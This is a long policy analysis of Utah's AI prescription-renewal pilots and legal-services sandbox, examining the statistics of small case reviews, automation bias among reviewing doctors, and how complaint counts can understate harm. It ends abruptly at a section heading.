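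The directors of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the state's AI office replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They declined to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. They wrote that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and said it should have made its recommendation in a public meeting. But they offered to share the pilot's data and to seek the board's views on future proposals.

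The reply is fairly convincing about the first phase but less so about the later ones, which the board had more reason to fear. In those phases, the main safeguard the reply relies on would no longer come before the patient receives the drug.

Another difference was that the board described how a careful clinician should handle a renewal, while the AI office described how busy clinicians often do. An AI that asks every patient about side effects and interactions could easily be better than a rushed approval from a queue and still be worse than a doctor who knows the patient. The pilot's agreement figures can't show whether this is true, because they don't compare AI renewals with either kind of care.

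Public Citizen supported the board's call for suspension. It warned that doctors under pressure to work quickly might rubber-stamp the AI's decisions, and wanted records of when they intervened or overruled it. The five-month results are mildly reassuring. Doctors questioned 9% of the recommended renewals and called 31% of the escalations too cautious, so they were not approving everything automatically. Their habits could still change as the number of cases grows.

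At the board's meeting on 18 June, representatives of the Federation of State Medical Boards said the federation's guidance treats AI as a tool to assist clinicians and does not cover autonomous use. Michelle McOmber of the Utah Medical Association said the association did not believe AI should replace care. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, complained that discussion had begun with how to do this rather than whether to, according to the minutes of the Utah Medical Board (2026). Members discussed setting up a working group with the AI office, and that group now reviews proposals for new pilots.

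A week later, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence of safety. It pointed out that an agreement rate alone does not show whether an AI misses clinically important problems or performs worse for some groups of patients. It also argued that doctors should stay involved because reviewers had rejected some renewals and wanted more information on others.

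This is the strongest objection because it concerns the decision Utah still has to make. Utah could accept it without stopping the first phase, which could help produce the missing evidence if outside researchers checked the AI's decisions against patients' full records.

### Psychiatric drugs

Utah had approved a second renewal pilot before most of this criticism appeared. The state signed an agreement with Legion Health in mid-March 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Legion's AI is allowed to renew maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety. It is not allowed to start treatment, change a dose, or renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines, or antipsychotics.

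The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cited access to mental health care as the main reason for the pilot. Most Utah counties have an official shortage of mental health providers, and the office estimates that as many as 500,000 residents lack adequate care. The risks differ from those of refilling blood pressure medication because a patient's mental state can deteriorate between visits. Legion's AI must immediately hand a patient over to a human if the patient shows signs of suicidal thinking, mania or a severe reaction, is pregnant, or asks for a human.

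Legion's agreement is also stricter than Doctronic's original one because it sets pass marks for the AI. A doctor reviews each of the first 250 requests in advance, and the AI passes if the doctor agrees with it more than 98% of the time, which allows at most four disagreements. The next 1,000 requests get an intensive review afterwards, and the required rate rises to more than 99%, which allows at most nine.

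Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of Legion's first threshold, and so would the more generous 97%. The comparison depends on how Legion's reviewers classify requests for more information, but it shows how much a numerical standard could matter. The AI office now says a clinical AI must ordinarily meet a numerical agreement rate before its supervision loosens.

### First prescriptions and pelvic floor care

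Utah added three pilots in October, covering initial acne prescriptions, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). All three could eventually operate without a human reviewing each decision (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026).

In August AI's refill pilot, as in Doctronic's and Legion's, a clinician must already have prescribed the drug, and the AI can't change it. The other two pilots, which the AI office calls "care pathway" pilots, go further because the AI assesses a new problem.

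Nolla Health's AI may diagnose mild acne and choose from a list of approved treatments that patients apply to the skin. The service starts at $4.99 a month. Bruce reports that a doctor approves each of the first 100 prescriptions, reviews decisions after they are made, up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew drugs for long-term conditions | Renew psychiatric drugs | Diagnose and treat mild acne |
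| Doctor approves in advance | First 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 prescriptions |
| Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th prescription |
| Later checks | 5% to 10% each month | Random sample each month | Sample each week |

Nolla's supervised stages are the shortest, although its AI has the harder task. It diagnoses the condition and chooses the drug, whereas a clinician has already done both before a renewal. Utah can justify the lighter review only by the lower stakes. A poor choice of acne cream usually causes nothing worse than irritation or wasted time. A missed diagnosis is a more serious concern, since other skin conditions can look like acne.

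Expect Fitness provides the pelvic floor service, which is aimed partly at women who have recently given birth. Its AI may screen symptoms, assess patients and deliver conservative physical therapy exercises, but it can't prescribe drugs.

Nolla's agreement corrects some problems in Doctronic's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) starts the 12-month term when the service opens to customers, so preparation won't use up part of Nolla's test. It also prohibits Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical or medical harm and requires the company to give the state its terms of service before launch.

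### The outside evaluators

Utah announced outside evaluators together with the new pilots (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). The state's own vetting matters more than usual because the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

According to the AI office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, staff first assess what a product does and which rules it needs the state to waive. Independent clinicians and the office's advisory network then examine the risks, evidence and safeguards, and the medical board's working group gives its views. Most applicants have to revise their plans several times. Third-party evaluators approved by the office will now carry out a further clinical and technical review of new proposals.

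Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on to the state's experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

Independent vetting addresses one of the main complaints about the Doctronic launch, but evaluators also need data on what happens after patients start using a product. Nolla's agreement allows the company to share de-identified patient data with auditors vetted by the AI office so they can validate its results. Doctronic's monthly reports to the state must include redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases, but its original agreement doesn't give an outside auditor access to the underlying data.

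## What a few hundred reviewed cases can prove

If doctors review 250 AI renewals and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1.2%. A review of that size can expose a system that fails often, but it is likely to miss rare harms. Without a comparison group, it also can't show whether the AI is safer than a busy clinic. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* (2026) says Utah's early results suggest that AI could safely take over routine renewals, but the numbers can't support that conclusion.

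### What a clean record shows

Suppose every renewal has the same chance, p, of containing a serious error, and one error does not make another more likely. The chance that a single renewal is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n renewals in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the error rate at which a clean record would have been a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. This shortcut is known as the rule of three.

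| Reviewed cases, no serious error found | Upper limit on the true error rate | Chance of meeting an error that occurs once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% |

The middle column gives upper limits, not estimates. The real rate may be far lower, and probably is if the doctors find no serious errors. But a regulator can't rule out an error rate of 1% with 250 cases. If the doctors find one serious error among the 250, the limit rises to about 1.9%.

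If a harm occurs once in 10,000 renewals, doctors would have to review about 30,000 renewals to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (solving 1 − 0.9999^n = 0.95 gives n = 29,956). In the last stage of the Doctronic pilot, doctors will review only 5% to 10% of renewals, so the company would have to process between 300,000 and 600,000 for doctors to review that many.

These figures assume that the cases are independent, but some of Doctronic's are not. The company told Fierce Healthcare that many patients renew several drugs in a row, and if the AI misses a patient's kidney disease on the first renewal, it will probably miss it on the next. Suppose each patient renews two drugs and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Then 250 renewals provide about as much information as 167 independent ones, and the upper limit is 1.8%. Utah used to count patients and now counts prescriptions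 within each drug group, which makes this problem a little worse, although it is an improvement in other ways.

A drug group can also mix very different risks. The formulary in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban, two powerful blood thinners. If the state uses those classes as its drug groups and half the renewals in this class are for aspirin, 250 cases without an error would include only 125 for the other drugs. The upper limit on the error rate for those drugs would then be 2.4%.

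### The margin of error on agreement

Utah published its agreement rates without case counts, so nobody outside the pilot can calculate their margins of error. Suppose, for illustration, that the results came from 250 requests and the AI recommended renewal in 180 of them (72%). If at least one doctor approved 175 of the 180, the agreement rate would be 97%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 94% to 99%. If the first doctor approved 164, the rate would be 91%, with an interval from about 86% to 94%.

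An AI can pass or fail by chance even when the state sets a pass mark. Legion Health's psychiatric AI passes its first stage if doctors disagree with no more than four of 250 decisions, which means an agreement rate above 98%. An AI with a long-run agreement rate of 97% would still pass about 13% of the time, and one with a rate of 99% would fail about 11% of the time. Those odds are tolerable for a first stage, but a pass does not establish that the true rate is above 98%. A stricter rule would require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 98%, which would take many more cases.

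### Comparing the AI with ordinary care

In its proposal, Doctronic promises reviews that will ensure "clinical equivalency" with traditional care. Showing this requires comparing Doctronic's error rate with that of traditional care, but the pilot measures only Doctronic's, and the rate for traditional care is mostly unknown.

Suppose that 0.5% of ordinary renewals contain a serious error, and that Utah wants to rule out an AI rate more than half a percentage point higher. This is called a non-inferiority test. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately:

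n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.005 × 0.995 / 0.005² ≈ 3,100

The 1.96 limits the chance of clearing an AI to 2.5% if its true error rate is half a point higher than that of ordinary care. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of clearing an AI that is exactly as good as ordinary care. The rest of the formula divides the variability of the two error rates by the square of the half-point difference.

About 3,100 cases per group is more than twice as many as the first two stages of Doctronic's original plan combined. Ruling out an increase of half a percentage point is also a fairly lenient test, because an increase that size would double the error rate. Ruling out an increase of a tenth of a point would take about 78,000 cases per group. The number of cases needed also depends on the assumed error rate for ordinary care. If 2% of ordinary renewals contained a serious error, the half-point test would need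 about 12,300 cases per group.

### What more cases would not fix

A larger pilot would narrow these margins, but it would still include only patients who chose to use the service. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged an "unknown self-selection bias in users" and expected the pilot's monitoring to address it. Monitoring users alone can't do that, because the office would also need to know about eligible people who didn't use the service. The bias could run in either direction. People who can pass an online identity check and photograph a pill bottle may be healthier than average, while people with no regular doctor may have undiagnosed problems.

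The doctors' judgment is another weak point. They review a recommendation the AI has already made, and people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced readers chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%.

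Language models seem to have a similar effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Half received AI suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Their diagnostic accuracy averaged 73%, against 85% for doctors whose suggestions had no deliberate errors, although all the doctors were free to ignore the AI.

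Doctors do not always follow an AI's recommendations. UCSF's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality* summarises a study of 461 urgent-care visits in Los Angeles, in which an AI assessed each patient before the doctor did. The doctor's final decision matched the AI's recommendation in 56.8% of cases. This is weak evidence that doctors don't simply defer to AI, since some may never have looked at the recommendation. Utah's reviewers did not always defer to the AI either.

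For Utah, the important number is the share of serious errors that the reviewers catch. If they catch half, 250 apparently clean cases are compatible with a true error rate of up to 2.4%, rather than 1.2%. The state could measure this share cheaply by having Doctronic slip invented cases with known errors into the doctors' queue. If the doctors caught 30 out of 40, the limit would be about 1.6%. The state could also have some doctors make their own decision before they see the AI's.

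Even a careful reviewer's agreement with the AI is only a proxy for what happens to the patient. In Doctronic's own diagnostic study, experts reviewed the cases where the AI and the clinician reached different diagnoses, and judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of them. If the clinician can be wrong in such cases, the clinician and the AI can also agree on a wrong diagnosis.

Some harm also appears long after the review. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, their medical situation has often changed. A patient on a blood thinner might develop a stomach ulcer, for example. According to Stanford Law School's summary of Michelle Mello's commentary, doctors also use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, so a patient could receive a series of correct renewals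 and still miss the visit at which a doctor would have found another problem. Reviewing the renewals one by one would not reveal this, and a 12-month pilot would have little time to detect it, particularly in patients who joined near the end.

Finally, the AI may change. According to TechTarget, Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. Doctronic proposes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, which could improve it but would also make earlier results less relevant. If 250 clean cases were spread evenly over five versions and each version had to be judged separately, the upper limit for each would be about 6%. That is too pessimistic for small updates. A sensible compromise would be to run every new version on a fixed set of difficult test cases and return to advance review if its decisions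 changed much.

### When a small test is enough

Supporters of staged release can reply that the early stages are meant to stop a bad system before it reaches many people, not to prove that the AI is safe. Reviewing 250 cases is a good way to catch such a system. An AI that made serious errors in 2% of renewals would have a 99% chance of making at least one in 250 cases, and at 5% it would be expected to make about 12. If the reviewers recognise the errors, a system this bad should not pass the review.

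The limits can also help a regulator choose the size of the next stage. After 250 cases without a serious error, an error rate of 1.2% is still plausible, so there might be up to about 12 serious errors among the next 1,000 patients. Loratadine, an allergy drug, has a wide safety margin, so even an inappropriate renewal will rarely do much damage. Requiring 30,000 reviewed cases before automating its renewals would be excessive, particularly if some patients currently go without their medicine. For apixaban, however, 12 wrong renewals could mean several serious bleeds.

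So the reply is persuasive for part of Utah's list. ICT&health reports that critics in the *New England Journal of Medicine* would similarly confine autonomous AI to narrowly defined, low-risk uses. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* also mentions possible benefits in "carefully defined settings". A list that runs from vitamins to blood thinners is not narrowly defined, although Utah counts each drug group separately, so it can at least move the safer groups forward first.

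The reply also depends on continued monitoring, and the planned sample may be too small for that. Suppose the service handles 1,000 renewals a month and an update raises the serious error rate to 1%. Patients would experience about ten serious errors that month. A 5% sample would have roughly a 40% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample would have a 63% chance. A random sample is useful for estimating the overall rate, but Utah could find problems sooner by also reviewing every renewal of the riskier drugs and a larger share of all renewals after each update.

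### A trial that Utah could afford

The easiest time to run a proper comparison is when a drug group leaves the first stage. Utah now plans to end advance review for everyone in the group at once. It could instead randomly assign consenting patients so that half have the AI's renewals sent straight to the pharmacy and half still have a doctor approve them first. Apart from chance, any difference in errors or outcomes would then be due to removing the doctor's advance review, which is the change the state has to decide on.

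This would not compare the AI with ordinary care, because both groups would start with the AI's interview. To make that comparison, Utah could offer the second group a telehealth appointment with a doctor who hasn't seen the AI's recommendation. Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit, so 3,100 appointments would cost about $120,000. Independent clinicians would then judge the renewals against each patient's full record, without knowing which route the patient had taken. Their time would probably cost more than the appointments, but the total would be small compared with most drug trials.

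Researchers could follow both groups for a year, using pharmacy records to see whether patients collected their medicine on time and hospital records to track admissions for bleeding, falls or kidney injury. Intermountain and University of Utah Health, the two health systems that have joined the state's experiment, would be natural partners. Researchers would need to count all patients in the group they were first assigned to, including those the AI escalated to a doctor. Otherwise the AI's group would contain only its easier cases.

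If Utah didn't want to assign individual patients, it could open the service at different pharmacies in a random order. Researchers would compare all eligible patients at pharmacies that had the service with those at pharmacies still waiting for it, whether or not they used it. This would deal with self-selection but dilute the effect. If only a tenth of eligible patients used the AI, the average difference would shrink to a tenth, and the study would need about 100 times as many people to detect it. Staggered access is therefore better suited to studying common outcomes, such as running out of medicine, than serious errors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy already plans to collect data in later phases on public health and effects on different patient groups, and staggered access would provide a comparison group.

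Eric Bressman, the University of Pennsylvania professor who favours licensing AI, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on renewals at the start. Doctronic could have supplied some before launch by having the AI interview volunteers who were also seeing their own doctors, and asking an independent panel to compare the two decisions. No patient would have received a drug based on the AI's decision. The test would have measured the AI's accuracy before the state had to rely on it, but rare harms would still have appeared only after many thousands of real renewals.

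## Finding harm through complaints and audits

In Utah's prescribing pilots, doctors check the early cases one by one. Most sandboxes have no such review and depend heavily on customers to report harm. The strongest safety claim for this approach comes from Utah's legal sandbox. By January 2024, its participants had delivered 76,216 services, and the state had received nine complaints about the harms it tracks. That record makes widespread, obvious harm unlikely. It is much weaker evidence about bad advice, because clients have to recognise it before they can complain.

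### How Utah looked for harm

Utah's Office of Legal Services Innovation tracked three harms. A client could get an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result, fail to exercise a legal right through ignorance or bad advice, or buy an unnecessary or inappropriate service. The court had adapted this list from a broader model by IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver. According to a comparison by Cornett and Bednarz, who work at IAALS, the institute's model also counted overpaying as a harm, such as when a firm overcharges for a competent will, which Utah's list left out. The institute's model judged a legal result against what the client's next best alternative would have achieved.

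Participants had to report what each client asked for and received, the price, the outcome and any complaint. Most reported monthly, but those closest to ordinary law firms reported quarterly. Clients could also complain directly to the office. The Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Sandbox Complaint Form* covers only the three harms and states that the office does not help resolve complaints, so a client who mainly wants a refund has little reason to fill it in.

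Some people the court consulted thought waiting for complaints was too passive. In March 2023 the court began requiring firms to survey every client. At a minimum, firms had to ask how likely the client was to recommend the service and how the client had benefited, but they did not have to ask whether anything had gone wrong.

When a complaint arrived, the office put the firm on watch and judged whether one of the three harms had probably occurred. If so, it asked the firm for an explanation and investigated further. Confirmed harm could lead to suspension or removal from the sandbox.

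The office's early test for a firm's overall record was much looser. According to the Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Innovation Office Activity Report* (2022), which covers the period to December 2021, a firm needed no further assessment until more than 10% of its customers had complained of harm. Above 25%, the office might recommend suspension. It chose these levels because studies in which experts reviewed lawyers' work typically found errors in a fifth to a quarter of cases.

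This confuses errors with complaints. About 10,000 clients had used the sandbox by then, and the office had recorded four harm complaints. If participants had made errors as often as the lawyers in those studies, 2,000 to 2,500 clients would have received flawed work. Many of the errors might have been harmless, and the sandbox firms might have been more careful than average. But if only a small fraction of clients notice and report errors, a firm could do a lot of damage without coming near the 10% threshold.

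Audits were the part of the system best suited to finding errors that clients had missed. In an audit, the firm gathered 20 files and removed the clients' identifying details, and two Utah lawyers with experience in the field reviewed them independently. Cornett and Bednarz do not mention random selection in their description of the procedure, so a firm may have been able to submit its better work. Audits were compulsory only for firms with little or no lawyer involvement, and the one such firm the court admitted never opened. The court could order audits of firms in the middle category, while the firms closest to ordinary practice were exempt.

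### Counting the complaints

The sandbox's supporters drew conclusions early. IAALS's *Data from Utah's Sandbox Shows Extraordinary Promise, Refutes Fears of Harm* appeared when clients had sought just over 3,000 services and the Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation had received two harm complaints. Later counts come from the office's 2022 activity report, *Office of Legal Services Innovation Update*, and from Cornett and Bednarz's November 2025 evaluation.

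| Date | Services | Harm complaints | Services per harm complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | about 3,000 | 2 | 1,500 |
| December 2021 | 12,721 | 4 | 3,180 |
| September 2022 | about 29,000 | 6 | about 4,800 |
| January 2024 | 76,216 | 9 | 8,468 |

The evaluation contains some arithmetic errors. Cornett and Bednarz put harm complaints at less than 0.01% of services, but nine in 76,216 is about 0.012%. All 14 complaints, including the five unrelated to the defined harms, come to 0.018%. They also report one complaint per 4,011 services, which would require 19 complaints. With 14, the rate is one per 5,444. They took the ratios from the office's own report, so the mistake may have started there. Every version of the rate is still very low.

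The choice of denominator matters a little more, because the office counted services and some clients used several. In December 2021 there were about 1.27 services for each client. At that ratio, the 76,216 services went to about 60,000 clients, and nine complaints would be a rate of 0.015% per client. The office also used the same total for services "sought" and "delivered", so the total may include work that firms never finished.

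The Stanford paper *Legal Innovation After Reform* (Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca, 2025) concluded that consumer harm "remains minimal". It reported 20 complaints in Utah through April 2025 and a "harm-to-service ratio" of about 1 to 5,869, according to the legal news site LawNext. If that ratio counts all 20 complaints, participants had delivered about 117,000 services. This total is plausible, because the sandbox was adding about 2,600 services a month in late 2023 and would have reached about 115,000 by April 2025 at that pace.

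The Stanford ratio therefore probably includes complaints unrelated to the three harms. It is almost the same as the comparable figure from the evaluation, which is one in 5,444 rather than the lower rate of one in 8,468.

The rate of harm complaints fell as the sandbox grew. The first 12,721 services led to four complaints, and the next 63,495 led to five. Firms may have improved, or the mix of legal work may have changed. Clients or firms may also have reported a smaller share of problems. With so few complaints, chance could explain some of the fall.

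### From complaints to harm

A complaint rate is the number of complaints divided by the number of services. It is related to harm as follows:

complaints = services × harm rate × chance that a harmed client notices and complains

Utah knows the number of complaints and the number of services, but not the other two quantities. Many combinations of those two would produce nine complaints. The table counts each service as going to a different person.

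| Assumed harm rate | People harmed | Share of them who complained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 9 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 76 | 12% |
| 1% | 762 | 1.2% |
| 5% | 3,811 | 0.24% |

The first row shows the usual reading of the Utah record, which is correct only if every harmed client complained. If services harmed 1% of clients, or about 762 people, nine complaints would mean that 1.2% of the harmed clients complained.

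A figure that low can easily arise. Suppose a fifth of harmed clients realise that something went wrong, a tenth of those complain to anyone, and half of those complaints reach the office. Only 1% of harmed clients would then appear in the state's data. These shares are hypothetical but plausible. Clients may complain only to the firm, post a bad review, hire another lawyer or give up.

Noticing the harm is the hardest part. Economists call a service a "credence good" if buyers can't easily judge its quality even after receiving it, and legal advice is a standard example. A badly drafted will can look fine until the client dies. A veteran who receives a benefit may never learn that a better application would have won a larger one. Someone who loses a case can't easily tell whether the advice was poor or the case was weak.

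Clients sometimes recognise even what is probably the hardest of the three harms to spot, failing to exercise a legal right through ignorance or bad advice. Three of the six harm complaints up to September 2022 were of this kind. Those three clients must have learned about the right eventually, but the data can't show how many others never did.

Complaints are better evidence about harm that clients can see, such as a missed court date or missing money. If one in ten such victims complained to the office, nine complaints would mean about 90 victims, or 0.12% of services. At that rate, the office would have expected about 380 complaints if visible harm had affected 5% of clients. Utah can therefore be fairly confident that its sandbox did not cause widespread harm of this kind.

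### What three audits add

IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation*, a summary of its findings, notes that three audits found no material or substantial harm and that the low number of complaints "aligns with these findings". It argues that the audits and complaints together suggest the sandbox is delivering services safely at scale.

This is the right kind of argument, because an experienced lawyer can find a mistake that the client missed. If thorough audits also found little harm, the main objection to relying on complaints would be much weaker. But three audits of 20 files each cover about 60 files, fewer than one in 1,000 services. Even if the files had been a random sample and none had shown harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the same rule of three that applies to Utah's prescription reviews.

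The audits may also predate most of the services. By January 2022 the office had collected material from three firms, and auditors had reviewed the material from two of them. If these are the three audits in the evaluation, they covered no services from the following two years, when participants delivered about five-sixths of the total.

The auditors also concluded only that the services were "at least satisfactory", which allows for some mistakes. At the error rates researchers have found among lawyers, 12 to 15 of the 60 files would contain an error, and the auditors could have found that many minor errors and still reached the same conclusion.

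In their full evaluation, Cornett and Bednarz are more cautious than their institute was in its summary, describing the data on service quality as "extremely limited". They also report that about 79% of services came from lawyers, lawyers' employees, or software that completed forms with a lawyer involved. The record therefore provides little evidence about software working alone, which Utah's medical pilots are moving towards.

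The evaluators also have ties to the programme. The court based the sandbox largely on a model that IAALS published. Lucy Ricca, one of the Stanford study's three authors, was the first executive director of the Utah office, according to Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025). Both institutions disclose these ties, which do not make the complaint counts wrong but are a good reason to have someone else audit the files.

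### The missing figures for ordinary lawyers

Utah's court told its innovation office to judge risk against the legal services people can already get. The same kind of comparison could also partly correct for harm that clients don't notice or report. If clients of sandbox firms and clients of ordinary lawyers are equally likely to notice and report harm, dividing one group's complaint rate by the other's cancels out that unknown likelihood and gives the ratio of their harm rates. If sandbox firms had half the complaint rate, they would also have half the harm rate.

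Utah can't make this comparison because nobody collects equivalent figures for ordinary lawyers. In a draft report of August 2026, a working group on legal technology wrote that complaints to a hotline about a few firms are not readily comparable to bar complaints, disciplinary actions or malpractice suits across a profession with thousands of providers (Utah Supreme Court committee papers, 2026). The group added that "it is not possible to glean much from an absence of data".

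Even with better records, the two groups might not be equally likely to complain. Sandbox firms had to tell clients where to send complaints, which should have led to more complaints. The type of work could also matter, since a client who loses custody of a child has more reason to complain than one who buys a standard contract.

Without a comparison, critics also can't show that sandbox firms do worse than ordinary lawyers, whose own error rate seems high.

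Expert auditors could supply the missing comparison by reading a random mixture of files from sandbox firms and ordinary lawyers without knowing which were which. Utah's office charged $2,000 for a 20-file audit and passed the whole fee to the auditor. At that price, reviewing 500 files from each group would cost about $100,000. Persuading ordinary firms to hand over their files would be harder, since the sandbox's reporting rules don't apply to them.

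### Arizona's low count and what reporters found

Another argument for the reforms is that opponents predicted widespread harm but have not been able to show it. This argument is harder to defend in Arizona, the other state in the Stanford study. Arizona's Supreme Court abolished the ban on nonlawyer ownership of law firms instead of creating a sandbox for legal services. It now licenses alternative business structures (ABSs), which are law firms that nonlawyers may own in whole or part.

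By April 2025 Arizona had approved 136 of these firms, and two had faced formal discipline along with their compliance lawyers. The Stanford researchers attributed both cases to procedural and oversight problems and found no systematic harm to consumers. Their evidence on harm in Arizona came from published disciplinary orders, an even narrower measure than complaints, because an order appears only after a regulator receives a complaint or discovers a problem, investigates it and decides to act.

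In early 2026 the *Arizona Republic*, a newspaper, looked for harm by interviewing clients and reading court records. LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026) summarises the results. More than a dozen licensed firms faced accusations that they had harmed clients or broken consumer protection laws. Alabama prosecutors were examining one firm's links to an allegedly deceptive scheme involving car accident victims. A woman in Texas accused another firm of making illegal automated calls and later settled with it. In California, a federal judge accused a third firm of luring authors out of a class-action settlement under misleading conditions. The newspaper found that only two firms had been disciplined, and it described the discipline as mild.

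Many of these are still accusations, and a dozen firms out of more than 130 is not necessarily an unusual rate. Natalie Knowlton, one of the Stanford researchers, told LawNext that she had not yet seen data showing that these firms harm consumers more often than other law firms. She is right, and the Republic's investigation could not show whether they do because it had no comparison group.

Still, the investigation weakens the claim that nobody has found the predicted harms, and it shows how an official count can miss them. At least half of Arizona's licensed firms do business in other states, and a client in Alabama or Texas may not think to complain to a regulator in Phoenix. Arizona's chief justice, Ann Timmer, told the newspaper that the court lacked the capacity to monitor firms constantly.

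These findings don't apply directly to Utah, which required firms to report on their services and collected complaints itself. But they show that it is risky to assume firms are safe because a regulator reports little harm.

### What complaints would miss in medicine

Complaints will matter more once doctors stop approving Doctronic's renewals in advance, and patients will notice some harms much more readily than others.

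| Harm | Would the patient probably complain? | Where it would appear |
|---|---|---|
| The renewal never reaches the pharmacy | Yes | Pharmacy records |
| The bottle contains the wrong drug or dose | Often, if the label or pills look unfamiliar | Pharmacy records |
| An acne treatment causes a rash | Often | Clinic notes |
| Potassium rises dangerously on lisinopril | Rarely, since there may be no early symptoms | Laboratory results |
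| A blood thinner that a doctor would have stopped causes a bleed | Sometimes, but the patient may blame the illness | Hospital records |
| An antidepressant triggers mania | Rarely, though a relative might | Emergency or psychiatric records |
| The patient dies | No, though a relative might | Death records |

Unsafe approvals are especially hard for patients to notice when they are renewing a prescription. They ask for a familiar drug and receive it, which feels like good service. A wrongful refusal is easier to notice because the patient doesn't get the medicine. If Utah judged the AI mainly by complaints, the company would have a reason to approve more requests, including some it should send to a doctor.

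To find the less visible harms, the state would have to link the company's log of renewals to patients' hospital, laboratory and death records. Researchers would choose the outcomes in advance, such as hospital admission for bleeding within 90 days of renewing a blood thinner, and compare their rate with the rate among similar patients whose clinicians had renewed the same drug. The comparison is needed because some people bleed on blood thinners even when every prescribing decision is correct. A doctor would still need to read individual cases to judge whether the AI had missed a warning sign.

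This would require secure access to records held by several organisations. Because the waiver exempts Doctronic's AI from creating ordinary medical records, researchers would also depend on the company's logs. Patients who received care outside Utah, or never sought care, could be missing from the data.

Complaints would remain useful because they can reveal harm quickly. If a software update started sending the wrong dose to pharmacies, patients and pharmacists might report it within days, while hospital data could take months to reach researchers. Pharmacists are especially useful because they see many patients' prescriptions and can recognise an error that each patient would miss.

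## Whether sandboxes change the general rules

Utah opened its legal sandbox partly to find out whether software could practise law without lawyers, but no such software ever served a client there. A Utah Supreme Court working group now proposes letting AI tools give legal advice anyway, relying mostly on evidence from outside the sandbox. Sandboxes in finance and mental health are more closely connected to general rules, although measured results seem to have played only a small part there too.

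### What it takes to learn from a trial

For a trial to inform a general rule, the regulator has to state a question in advance, such as whether clients of legal software miss more deadlines than clients of lawyers. It then has to collect data that could answer the question, publish the data so others can check them, and base its decision on the answer.

Suppose dropping a rule would bring a benefit of 10 if a new service is safe and a loss of 20 if it isn't, and the regulator thinks there is an 80% chance it is safe. Dropping the rule immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A trial that always revealed the truth would let the regulator drop the rule only for a safe service, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The trial is therefore worth 8 − 4 = 4 before counting its costs. A trial that detected an unsafe service only half the time would be worth 2. If the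 regulator would make the same decision whatever the trial showed, even a perfect trial would be worth nothing for that decision.

### The question in Utah

In 2019 the Utah Supreme Court voted unanimously to pursue a plan to use "entrepreneurship, capital, and machine learning" in legal services, according to LawSites' *Utah Supreme Court Votes to Approve Pilot Allowing Non-Traditional Legal Services* (2019). ABA Journal's *Nonlawyers could invest in law firms and own legal businesses* reported that a new regulator would gather data and test revisions before the final step of granting permanent licences.

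In a September 2024 letter that Cornett and Bednarz quote, the court described the sandbox as a test of whether new regulation "can increase access to legal services without increasing consumer harm". Answering that requires baselines for both access and harm. Utah has no baseline for harm, and the court had admitted in March 2023 that it had very little data on how the reforms might be benefiting consumers. The evaluators do not describe any level of access or harm at which the court would make the changes permanent.

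Firms never received the permanent licences either. Cornett and Bednarz found in their process evaluation that a firm could earn an annual licence after 12 satisfactory months and 50 to 150 completed services, depending on the type of firm. The annual licence reduces the firm's reporting duties but expires with the pilot. Some firms said they hesitated to take part because they were unsure what would follow.

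### Who took part

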